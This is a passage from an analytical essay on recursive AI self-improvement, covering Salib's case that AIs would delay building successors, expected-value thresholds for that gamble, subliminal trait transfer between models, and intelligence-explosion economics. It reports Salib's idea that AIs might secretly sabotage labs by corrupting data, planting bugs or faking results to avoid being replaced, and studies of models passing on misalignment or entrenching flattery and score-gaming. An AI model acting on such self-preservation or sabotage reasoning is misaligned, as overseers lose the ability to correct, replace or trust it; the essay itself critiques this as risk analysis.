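Salib thinks an AI will most likely recognise the risk first, then learn to improve itself, and only later learn to align the result. He expects easier abilities to come first, and he thinks each of these abilities includes the one before it. To recognise the risk, an AI has to know that it has goals and that a more capable agent might have different ones. To improve itself, it needs both that knowledge and skill at AI research. Aligned AIs are rare among capable ones, so anyone looking for one will probably find many misaligned ones first. Humans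 fit this pattern, since most people can follow the argument for AI risk, a few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment.

He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time when AIs reach roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". People would then be about as capable as the AIs and might solve alignment first.

Salib argues that most of the dangerous orders in which AIs could gain abilities would be likely only in a world that was safe for other reasons. If AIs regularly learned alignment before they learned to improve themselves, alignment would have to be easier than research that people can already do, so people should solve it soon. This argument is clever but overlooks two possibilities. Alignment may be easy for an AI but not for people, especially if the AI can run thousands of experiments on copies of itself. And a company could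 have a working method within reach and still not use it in time.

The claim that self-improvement includes recognising the risk is even weaker. AI research involves a lot of coding and testing, and a system could be very good at both without any notion of its own goals. Salib excludes such systems by definition because people would be using them to improve AI, though he does call them a serious danger.

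Progress has not levelled off since he wrote. Models that can explain the argument for AI risk now do a growing share of AI companies' research. His prediction could still be right, because it assumes that AIs get their way, and nobody is letting them. But the continued progress suggests that whether AIs get their way matters more than the prediction itself.

### When would the gamble pay?

Salib's cautious AI waits until it has solved alignment before it builds a successor. An AI that chooses by expected value would not wait that long, because it needs only good enough odds of success.

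Suppose, for illustration, that the AI values carrying on as it is at 1, having an aligned successor at 10, and having a misaligned one at 0. If the successor has probability *p* of being aligned, building it has an expected value of 10*p*, which is higher than the value of carrying on when *p* is above 10 per cent.

Now add a rival. If the AI doesn't build, there is an even chance that somebody else will build a system that leaves it with nothing. Waiting is then worth only 0.5, and building pays above 5 per cent. More generally, if S is the value of the status quo, V the value of an aligned successor, and *q* the chance that a rival builds when the AI does not, the AI should build when

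p × V > (1 − q) × S

This assumes that building first stops the rival. If the rival would build nine times in ten, the threshold falls to 1 per cent.

V, the value of an aligned successor relative to the status quo, matters as much as the rival does. An AI that wants to fill the galaxy with paperclips might value an aligned successor at a thousand times the status quo, and should then gamble on a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting one, even without a rival. An AI that wants one well-run factory might value an aligned successor at only 1.2 times the status quo, and would then need an 83 per cent chance. The argument for restraint therefore works best for AIs with modest goals, which are less frightening to begin with, because an AI with insatiable goals has the strongest reason to gamble.

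A misaligned successor could also have some value to AI1. If AI2 mostly casts paperclips but bends a few, AI1 might value the result at 0.5, which would lower the threshold without a rival from 10 per cent to just over 5. If AI2 would bend more metal as a side activity than AI1 ever could, AI1 should build it however unlikely it is to share AI1's goal.

An AI might have reason to delay building a successor. Suppose it could build one now with a 20 per cent chance of success, or study the problem for a year and raise that chance to 40 per cent. If it has no rival, it should study first. If there is an even chance that a rival builds one during that year, waiting also gives the AI a 20 per cent chance of success, so it has no reason to prefer either option.

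On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they expect AIs that can improve themselves will do so, because being smarter helps with almost any aim. They suggest that an AI made by today's methods might work out how to build a more comprehensible kind of AI that can understand itself. That would raise *p*, and Salib underrates this possibility. But their reason for expecting self-improvement doesn't settle the matter, because a smarter successor helps with AI1's aim only if it shares that aim.

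### Could it prove that a successor is safe?

An AI might want more than good odds that its successor will share its goal. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward way to do this with logic runs into a problem called the Löbian obstacle.

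Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that the action will achieve its goal. All its proofs use the same set of axioms and rules, called T. It wants to build a successor that also acts only on proofs in T. It can't check every action the successor will take, because the successor is meant to be cleverer and think of things the agent hasn't. The agent therefore needs a general guarantee that whenever an action can be proved in T to achieve the goal, it really does.

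The agent can't get this guarantee from T because of Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. The theorem applies to any system that, like T, is strong enough for arithmetic. For any statement P, if T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can prove P itself. Suppose T could prove that all its own proofs about paperclips are correct, and let P be "melting down every paperclip will make more paperclips". T could then prove "if T proves P, then P is true", so by Löb's theorem it could prove P. T would be useless because it could prove false statements like this one.

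The agent can vouch for a successor that reasons from weaker axioms, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. A machine that rewrites its own code has the same problem, according to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), since it can't even affirm that its present reasoning is sound. The paper mentions some workarounds, such as letting the successor prove theorems but never act, or limiting which parts of its code the machine may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) found the same obstacle in several standard logics of knowledge and belief, and offered two logics that avoid it.

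*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that AI has succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning, and that a proof about the world is no more reliable than its assumptions, for example that the agent's memory is accurate. Language models aren't built to act only on proofs, so the obstacle doesn't apply to them in the form Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found.

A related problem does affect current methods. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider an automatic "gate" that decides whether an AI should adopt a proposed update. The gate can be a set of tests or another AI reviewing the update, as long as it always finishes with an answer. Ideally, it would accept every real improvement and nothing else.

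They prove that no gate can do this for every possible program. Their proof uses an update that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. Adding randomness doesn't help. Keeping the gate secret makes such an update harder to find, but it still exists.

A gate can work if it runs a fixed number of candidates for a fixed time and judges them only on what they do in that time. But Moser and colleagues show that such a gate can accept updates that reduce the number of tasks an AI can do. Suppose an AI can do ten tasks correctly, but too slowly for the test, so it scores 0. An update makes it fast at one task and wrong at another. Its score rises to 1 and the gate accepts the update, although the AI now gets only nine tasks right. After five such updates, it scores 5 and can do only five of the ten tasks.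 This can happen without any attempt to deceive the gate. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

An AI could instead require a proof for each update. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the change would raise its expected utility. If its proof system is sound, this design accepts no bad updates, but it also misses infinitely many good ones.

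All of these results concern guarantees, and Moser and colleagues say theirs don't rule out self-improvement. The AI in the example with invented numbers needed a 10 per cent chance, not a proof. But the risk accumulates over generations. If each successor has an 80 per cent chance of keeping its maker's goal, the chance that ten in a row all keep it is about 11 per cent. An AI that expected a long line of successors would want to be much surer of each one, or to have fewer of them.

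### Do models pass on their traits?

There is now some evidence about what one model inherits from another. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called *subliminal learning*, and *Nature* published their paper in 2026. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but when asked for its favourite animal, it may answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

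Researchers can check that the teacher's preference is the cause by training a second student on numbers from a model that wasn't instructed to have that preference, as in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026).

A student that starts from the same base model as its teacher can also inherit misalignment, even after filtering has removed every visible trace of it from the data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports this and found subliminal learning on seven new tasks. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which traits passed through paraphrased text, and even through text that contradicted them. Transfer is most consistent between models with a common origin, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that it can also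 happen between different models if the teacher answers a broad enough range of questions.

This weakens Salib's claim that aligning AI2 is about as hard for AI1 as aligning AI1 is for people. If AI2 starts from the same base, AI1 might pass on its leanings just by writing some of the training data, without understanding where in its network they come from. People can't pass on their own leanings this way. A company that screens the training data for signs of a bad goal could also still end up passing that goal from AI1 to AI2.

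A student model often inherits its teacher's trait only roughly. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gave teachers a favourite colour, such as emerald, and tracked which of 30 colours their students came to favour. Students often moved towards similar colours, and sometimes a related colour gained more than the teacher's own. A human maker might not mind a shift from one green to another, but a shift from bending to casting would matter to AI1.

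Skills seem to pass from teacher to student models less easily than tastes. *Beyond Owls* (2026) used a teacher that had learned a task whose answer is always four whole numbers, then trained students on unrelated text. One student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next words. Its answers explained about 38 per cent of the variation in the correct ones, compared with 92 per cent for the teacher. Another student was trained only on the words the teacher produced. It learned to always reply with four numbers, but its answers explained none of the variation.

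Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal learning is a reliable channel. Most experiments on openly available models use LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. They found that the effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on context. Before training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers about animals. After training, it did so in up to 50.4 per cent of answers when the conversation opened with the same standard instruction as in training, but in only 12.9 per cent when there was no opening instruction. A preference that depends so much on the opening instruction is far from a final goal. Their result doesn't explain everything, because Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning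 service works.

Engineers can also reduce the effect. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and Fan (2026) changed the training method and cut the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55 to 6.45 per cent, with little loss on the main task.

An AI that wanted to shape its successor could also write about the matter openly. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested the effect of adding made-up scenarios and stories about well-behaved AIs to a model's training data. Material added late in training changed the model's rate of misaligned answers more than material added early.

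The closest thing to AI1 retraining itself is an experiment in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026). The researchers gave models a fault, such as flattering the user or gaming their scores, then had them label new examples and trained them on their own labels, using several methods. The fault tended to grow or shrink depending on what it was, whereas it should have stayed about the same if the models had simply passed on their existing tendencies. Flattery got worse in most runs with every method, while two of the methods reduced score-gaming in 80 per cent of runs. Even a model trained only on its own labels can therefore end up with different tendencies, and it would have been hard to guess which ones would grow.

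These experiments concern small tendencies in models that had no control over their own training. They suggest that a successor would probably inherit some of its maker's tendencies, but not accurately enough for an AI to rely on if it wanted to preserve one exact goal.

### Whose decision is it?

An AI acts on its own estimate of *p*, which may be wrong. If it believes that a successor has a 30 per cent chance of sharing its goal when the true figure is 3 per cent, it will build when it shouldn't. When there are many AIs, only one has to make this mistake for a successor to be built. Suppose there are twenty, each with a 5 per cent chance of making it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them builds is 64 per cent. Copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure could be very different, but the first AI to build will still tend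 to be one that overestimated *p*.

Salib hopes that AIs could agree not to build successors. At first very few AIs would be able to improve themselves, and they might show each other their code, or predict each other because they were copies. People have so far failed to make such an agreement, and Salib thinks one reason may be an arms race between companies and between countries. He notes that this arms race may be a stag hunt, a game with two stable outcomes: either everyone builds, for fear that the others will, or nobody does. That may be somewhat easier to resolve than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building no matter what the other does.

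Salib partly acknowledges a problem with showing code, which is that an AI's intentions are as hard to find in its code as its goals are. If AI1 could read another AI's plans from its network, it could probably read AI2's as well, and then it would have much less reason to hold back from building AI2. The ability that would help AIs keep such an agreement would therefore also make them need it less.

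Salib also suggests that AIs might stop *people* from building anything better, by corrupting researchers' data, planting bugs, damaging hardware or faking results that lead nowhere. They would have a motive, since companies tend to stop running obsolete models. He presents this as a way AIs might save humanity from itself. Perhaps they would, but AIs that secretly sabotage laboratories to keep themselves in use are already out of their makers' control.

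For now, AI companies decide whether to build successors, and they want to. For *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities, and 20 of them ranked automating AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. The companies are pursuing it anyway. OpenAI's chief scientist has called automating scientific discovery one of the company's main priorities, and OpenAI plans to build automated researchers that improve AI itself. After the interviews, 1,224 employees of AI companies signed a statement warning that their employers "could be close to automating AI research".

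A model that objected to this work wouldn't have much leverage, because its makers could retrain it or switch to a less reluctant model, like those that usually didn't refuse in Fabien Roger's tests. The work also doesn't have to look like building a successor. An AI that fixes a bug in training code or writes practice problems may have no reason to consider what goal the resulting system will have.

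An AI with no desire to improve itself could still build a successor with a different goal if it does as it is told and its makers can't tell what the next system will pursue. Field describes a later phase in which AI systems run whole cycles of research and get better results when people stop overseeing them. Some of the researchers he interviewed expect companies to remove people from the process at that point, which would leave the checking to AIs.

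Companies that give these orders face the same gamble as the AI. A company that expects a competitor to build the system anyway has a reason to accept worse odds than it would without competition, and its competitor can reason the same way. People do have one advantage over Salib's AIs, because they can make an agreement by inspecting each other's data centres instead of reading each other's networks.

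## What would a runaway rise in AI capability require?

AI companies would need time to reach an agreement like that, and engineers would need time to find and correct a flaw in an AI's goal. Premise 6 is that recursive self-improvement would raise AI capability too quickly for either. Its plausibility depends on whether improvements in AI speed up further research more than the growing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down.

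### Bostrom's eighteen months

Bostrom's model of takeoff uses two quantities. *Optimisation power* is the effort that goes into improving an AI, weighted by the quality of that effort. *Recalcitrance* is the effort needed to raise the AI's intelligence by one unit.

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

In his worked example, people at first supply a constant effort, *c*, and the system's intelligence, *I*, doubles every 18 months. Each doubling adds twice as many units of intelligence as the one before, so constant effort can keep up this pace only if recalcitrance, the difficulty of adding each unit, falls as 1/*I*.

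Then the AI starts to help. Its contribution is proportional to its intelligence, and the clock starts when it contributes as much as the people do:

d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*) × *I*

At that moment the total effort has doubled, so the next doubling of intelligence would take nine months even if the AI's contribution stayed the same. Because its contribution grows, the doubling takes 7.5 months. Intelligence has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

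In *exponential* growth every doubling takes equally long, while in *hyperbolic* growth the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Nobody expects infinite intelligence, and the hyperbolic model must fail before then. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), the philosopher David Thorstad points out how slow exponential growth can be by comparison. At 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even with a doubling every two years it takes twenty.

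Real quantities sometimes follow a hyperbolic curve for a while. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. But growth slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

### Thorstad's case for doubt

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. But he denies anyone has shown that their intelligence would then grow faster and faster until it was orders of magnitude above ours. He first argues that such growth would be extraordinary, so the claim needs extraordinary evidence, and showing that physics allows it isn't enough.

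He also argues that good ideas become harder to find, and compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish go first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry kept adding researchers and money as the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold. Artificial researchers would face the same problem, because they too would be left with the harder ideas.

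Bottlenecks are another reason to doubt a runaway rise. If engineers could make nine-tenths of a computation instantaneous but could not speed up the rest, the whole would run only ten times faster. Better hardware also requires mines, factories and power stations, which nobody can make thousands of times more efficient overnight.

Chips also face physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more tightly makes overheating harder to prevent.

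Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. For intelligence to grow exponentially, computing power would then have to grow faster than exponentially, and hyperbolic growth in intelligence would require even more.

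Thorstad thinks the best-known philosophical arguments fail to overcome these doubts. Chalmers had proposed that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than an average person, designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when there were plenty of easy discoveries to make. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, because some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but still unable to design a computer.

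Bostrom gives five reasons to expect low recalcitrance, meaning that an AI's intelligence would be easy to increase. Three are that an AI copied from a human brain could be simplified to run faster, that an AI could read the whole Library of Congress, and that it could move to better hardware. Thorstad finds these plausible but sees no reason they should lead to a runaway rise in capability. Humanity already has the Library of Congress, for example, and "this knowledge has only taken us so far". Bostrom's other two reasons are that one clever software insight might be enough, and that an AI's general reasoning might become good enough to drive its own improvement. Thorstad regards these as restatements of the claim that Bostrom needs to support.

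The 18-month example also takes its starting rate from Moore's law and assumes that constant effort produced that rate, when the effort actually grew enormously. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance has been rising and that Bostrom's own model, once corrected, would not even give exponential growth.

The eighteenfold figure measures the rise in effort needed for each doubling, whereas recalcitrance is the effort needed for each extra unit of intelligence. A doubling in 2014 added a few million times as many transistors as a doubling in 1971, so the effort per extra transistor fell steeply. If intelligence rises in proportion to the number of transistors, recalcitrance fell, much as Bostrom assumed, but if it rises by a fixed amount with each doubling, as the chess ratings suggest, recalcitrance rose eighteenfold. Without an agreed unit of intelligence, we can't tell from the history of chips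 which of these happened.

### A loop that can speed up or fizzle

Economists mostly avoid this difficulty by measuring the efficiency of AI software instead of its intelligence. Efficiency doubles when the software gets the same results from half as much computation. The *returns parameter*, r, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

Suppose AI has taken over all AI research and the number of chips is fixed. When software doubles in efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Suppose also that twice as many researchers get twice as much done. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last one, and twice as many researchers are doing it, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

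2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 2, for instance, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the last. But the workforce has also doubled, so the work takes only 0.71 times as long. The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes six months.

| | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, relative to the last | 0.71 | 1 | 1.35 |
| Length of the fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 6 months | 20 months |
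| Time for a thousandfold improvement | 20 months | 5 years | 27 years |
| Time for endless doublings | 20.5 months | no limit | no limit |

At r = 2, growth is hyperbolic, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 3.4 times the length of the first. At r = 1, growth is exponential. At r = 0.7, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

Research gets harder in every column of the table, including the one with the explosion, so diminishing returns don't rule out a runaway. A runaway depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. If it does, improvements can come faster even while each one takes more work. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes a similar point about writing, printing and digital networks, which let more people build on shared results.

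At the Moore's law rate of one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose eighteenfold over the same period, which is just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of transistors, an r of roughly 5. If chips had been able to design and make better chips without people or factories, Moore's law, which is Thorstad's leading example of declining research productivity, would have been a runaway.

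His point about sublinear growth also has less force here, because the loop needs more researchers, not cleverer ones. Even if capability rises by only one fixed step each time software doubles, those steps will come faster and faster when r is above 1. In the model, at least, software then grows hyperbolically, and capability, which counts the doublings, would become infinite on the same date as the software.

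The assumption that twice as many researchers get twice as much done is optimistic, since they may duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. Suppose that doubling the workforce raises its output by only 41 per cent, and that r is still 2. Each doubling of software then takes 0.84 times as long as the one before, and an endless series of doublings takes 6.3 times as long as the first doubling, instead of 3.4 times, so the explosion still happens, but later. In a report that *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites, the economist Phil Trammell argues that limits on parallel work could delay a runaway even after AI has taken over research.

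### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, looked at how quickly research effort has improved AI algorithms and concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, cites newer figures from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Their central estimates of r for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

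In the simple model, software must become about 130 times as efficient as at the start for the pace of progress to increase tenfold if r is 1.9, and a million times as efficient if r is 1.2. For comparison, better algorithms cut the computation needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of about 700 in seven years. Nobody knows whether a millionfold improvement on the same chips is possible, and r would fall as software approached its limits.

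The evidence on r is also weak. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show that if progress is steady, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that effort grows about threefold a year. Published estimates of efficiency growth also include threefold a year, which would make r about 1. But one estimate covering every stage of development is tenfold, which would make r about 2.1. Another study, which looked only at pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, found 2.5-fold annual growth for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. Those rates would make r about 0.8 and 0.4.

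The difference between large and small models is also a reason for caution about the method. If new algorithms have helped mainly because companies kept building bigger models, some of the progress we credit to research came from having more chips. AI researchers working with a fixed number of chips would then make slower progress than the historical record suggests.

### Would the chips run out?

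AI research requires testing ideas, which can take a great deal of computing power, or "compute". If AI multiplied the number of researchers by a thousand but not the number of chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting to run experiments. The simple model leaves out this limit, and so does *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models when AI labour can replace human labour but doesn't include shortages of compute for training and experiments.

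Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour can replace compute by estimating the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), between them. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, meaning researchers can make up for missing compute by, for example, designing their experiments more carefully. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers soon become almost useless without extra compute. If σ is 0.5 and the two inputs start out equally important, even an unlimited supply of researchers can only double the research effort without more compute.

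If labour and compute are substitutes, a runaway needs r above 1. If they are complements, it needs research to get so much easier as software improves that a fixed number of people could produce a runaway without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, so in their model whether a runaway happens depends almost entirely on σ.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, which measures how easily compute and researchers can substitute for each other, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives a σ of 2.58, which makes a runaway possible. But the leading models also grew, and a company may need to run its experiments at close to the size of those models. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and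 Wu counted experiments instead of compute, σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

The same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the models. The data are especially poor for the pessimistic version, in which they do. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, which amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company can run has never changed. A later estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, is that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10 per cent. An error in the ratio wouldn't matter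 if the ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

One reply from defenders of a runaway is that experiments and training runs might keep getting faster, since Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have made both more efficient in the past. But Whitfill and Wu note that such advances increase what a company can do with its compute for experiments and its compute for training by the same proportion, so they don't increase the number of experiments it can run at the size of its leading models.

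The better reply is that small experiments can predict what will work in large models. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. But a fixed advantage doesn't remove the bottleneck. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments, which Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly achieve. They call the evidence on compute mixed.

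### Growth spurts

Even with enough compute, the loop could stall if AI can improve only part of a system. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI that can improve only one of the two algorithms a system depends on. If each algorithm uses half the compute and the AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the whole system becomes 1.8 times as efficient. A thousandfold improvement to that algorithm would make the whole system only about twice as efficient. The result is a "growth spurt", in which progress speeds up and then stops until the AI learns to improve the other algorithm. They think it very likely that AI will be better at some parts of the work than others, and expect the largest gains where it is easy to check whether a change has worked.

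For the same reason, AI might advance quickly in programming and mathematics but slowly in fields where checking results takes months. Runaway improvement in the efficiency of algorithms might therefore leave an AI without some of the skills it would need to get its way when people oppose it.

Time could be a constraint too. A large training run can take three months or more, so a runaway would be fairly slow if every generation needed one. Companies can shorten the wait by improving an existing model with further training, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go. They also say the supply of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. Models can generate their own practice material in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but biology may still require slow laboratory work.

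### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

All these estimates of r concern a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether today's partial automation could already sustain an acceleration without more people or chips. They multiply three numbers:

return to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of software efficiency

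Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three terms is above 1, with capability measured by Epoch AI's index. The first term is the return to research, r, which is assumed to be 1. The second is the proportional increase in research effort from each extra point on the index. The third is how much the index rises as software efficiency improves. It is set at 6.5, which means that the index rises by about 4.5 points whenever software efficiency doubles. The second term must then be above 0.15, so each extra point has to raise research effort by at least 15 per cent. At that rate, a doubling of software efficiency roughly doubles research effort, just as in the simple model at r = 1.

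Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so it would meet the condition if switching to it made Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive.

Hardly any direct evidence exists on this, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for software engineers. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. On this estimate, doubling software efficiency would raise research effort by only about half, and this feedback is too weak to sustain an acceleration.

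The estimate is sensitive to its inputs. If r were 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, the threshold would fall from 15 to about 8 per cent, and 9 per cent per point would be just enough. But the fourfold figure comes from engineers judging their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Technical workers in another survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain would be only about 4 per cent per point, which is too low for any published value of r.

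An average over the whole period may also hide a rise towards the end. Cunningham and colleagues expect each new point to be worth more than the last, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. (What AI companies have measured since then is a separate matter.)

### A burst without a runaway

Even if r is below 1, full automation could bring several years of progress in a single year. The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down after AI has taken over the research, not how large the initial jump is.

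The jump in research labor could be very large. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AIs reached expert level at today's running costs, one such company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

Suppose software has been doubling once a year and automation suddenly multiplies research effort by ten. The next doubling takes 1.2 months. With r at 0.7, the following ones take 1.6, 2.2, 2.9 and 3.9 months, so software doubles five times in the first year. Each doubling takes longer than the last, but progress takes almost three years to fall back to its old pace. By then software has doubled about eight times instead of three.

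A shortage of compute would limit this burst as well. If labour and compute are complements, a thousand times as many researchers might only double the effort, and the burst would be barely noticeable. The burst would also be less sudden if AI took over research one task at a time, as seems to be happening, because the same gain would be spread over several years.

Davidson and Tom Houlden therefore treat the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits of software as separate quantities from r. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), they guess that a software explosion has about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten years into the same period.

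### Who has to prove what?

Thorstad says that we should give a runaway rise in AI capability a low probability until its defenders produce strong evidence. This is a reasonable demand for the claim he attacks, that growth will stay explosive over many orders of magnitude and make machines as far superior to us as we are to mice. It is less reasonable for the possibility that three years of progress will take one year, because the pace would only have to triple, and only for that year.

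Sceptics who predict steady progress also need to support that prediction. AI has improved at a fairly constant rate while companies roughly tripled both their staff and their chips each year. If software starts to do the work of the staff, one of these main inputs will grow differently, and it isn't obvious why the old trend should continue.

Cunningham and one of his eight co-authors work at METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, which published their notes on the paper. They do not find the evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks overwhelming, and so "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". They also call their calibration "very loose". Thorstad could accept all of this and still think a runaway unlikely. To show that a runaway is the likely result of automating AI research, someone would need evidence that r is above 1 and that compute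 won't get in the way, and the published estimates disagree on both points. Much less evidence is needed to argue only that governments should prepare for one.

Much of the missing evidence already exists inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask these companies to publish how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI models. They also suggest that companies ask their research managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve almost nothing, a runaway rise driven by software would be much less likely.

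## How much is AI speeding up AI research so far?

Anthropic has published some of this evidence, and in the autumn of 2026 it showed outside researchers much more. The figures range from a 15 per cent gain to a twelvefold one, mostly because they measure different things. An engineer can write eight times as much code without doing eight times as much research, and a company can do more research without its models improving any faster. Premise 6 is about how fast the models improve, which is the hardest of these to measure.

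### More code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. It also reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this second figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code and not their quality.

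Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would probably never have spent four years of an engineer's time on them, so it didn't save four years of work.

Anthropic also tests each new model on a small piece of research. The model gets code that trains a small AI and has to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

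In that test, people set the goal and a computer checks the result. To test judgment, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent. Anthropic picked moments when the researcher could have done better, so the result doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than researchers. It does suggest that newer models have better judgment than older ones, provided the judging copy is reliable.

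Anthropic acknowledges that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals. It argues that this may not matter much, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This argument has some merit, but the work AI can't do still limits the speedup. If choosing goals takes a tenth of researchers' time and AI can't help with it, research output can rise at most tenfold, and checking Claude's work also takes people's time.

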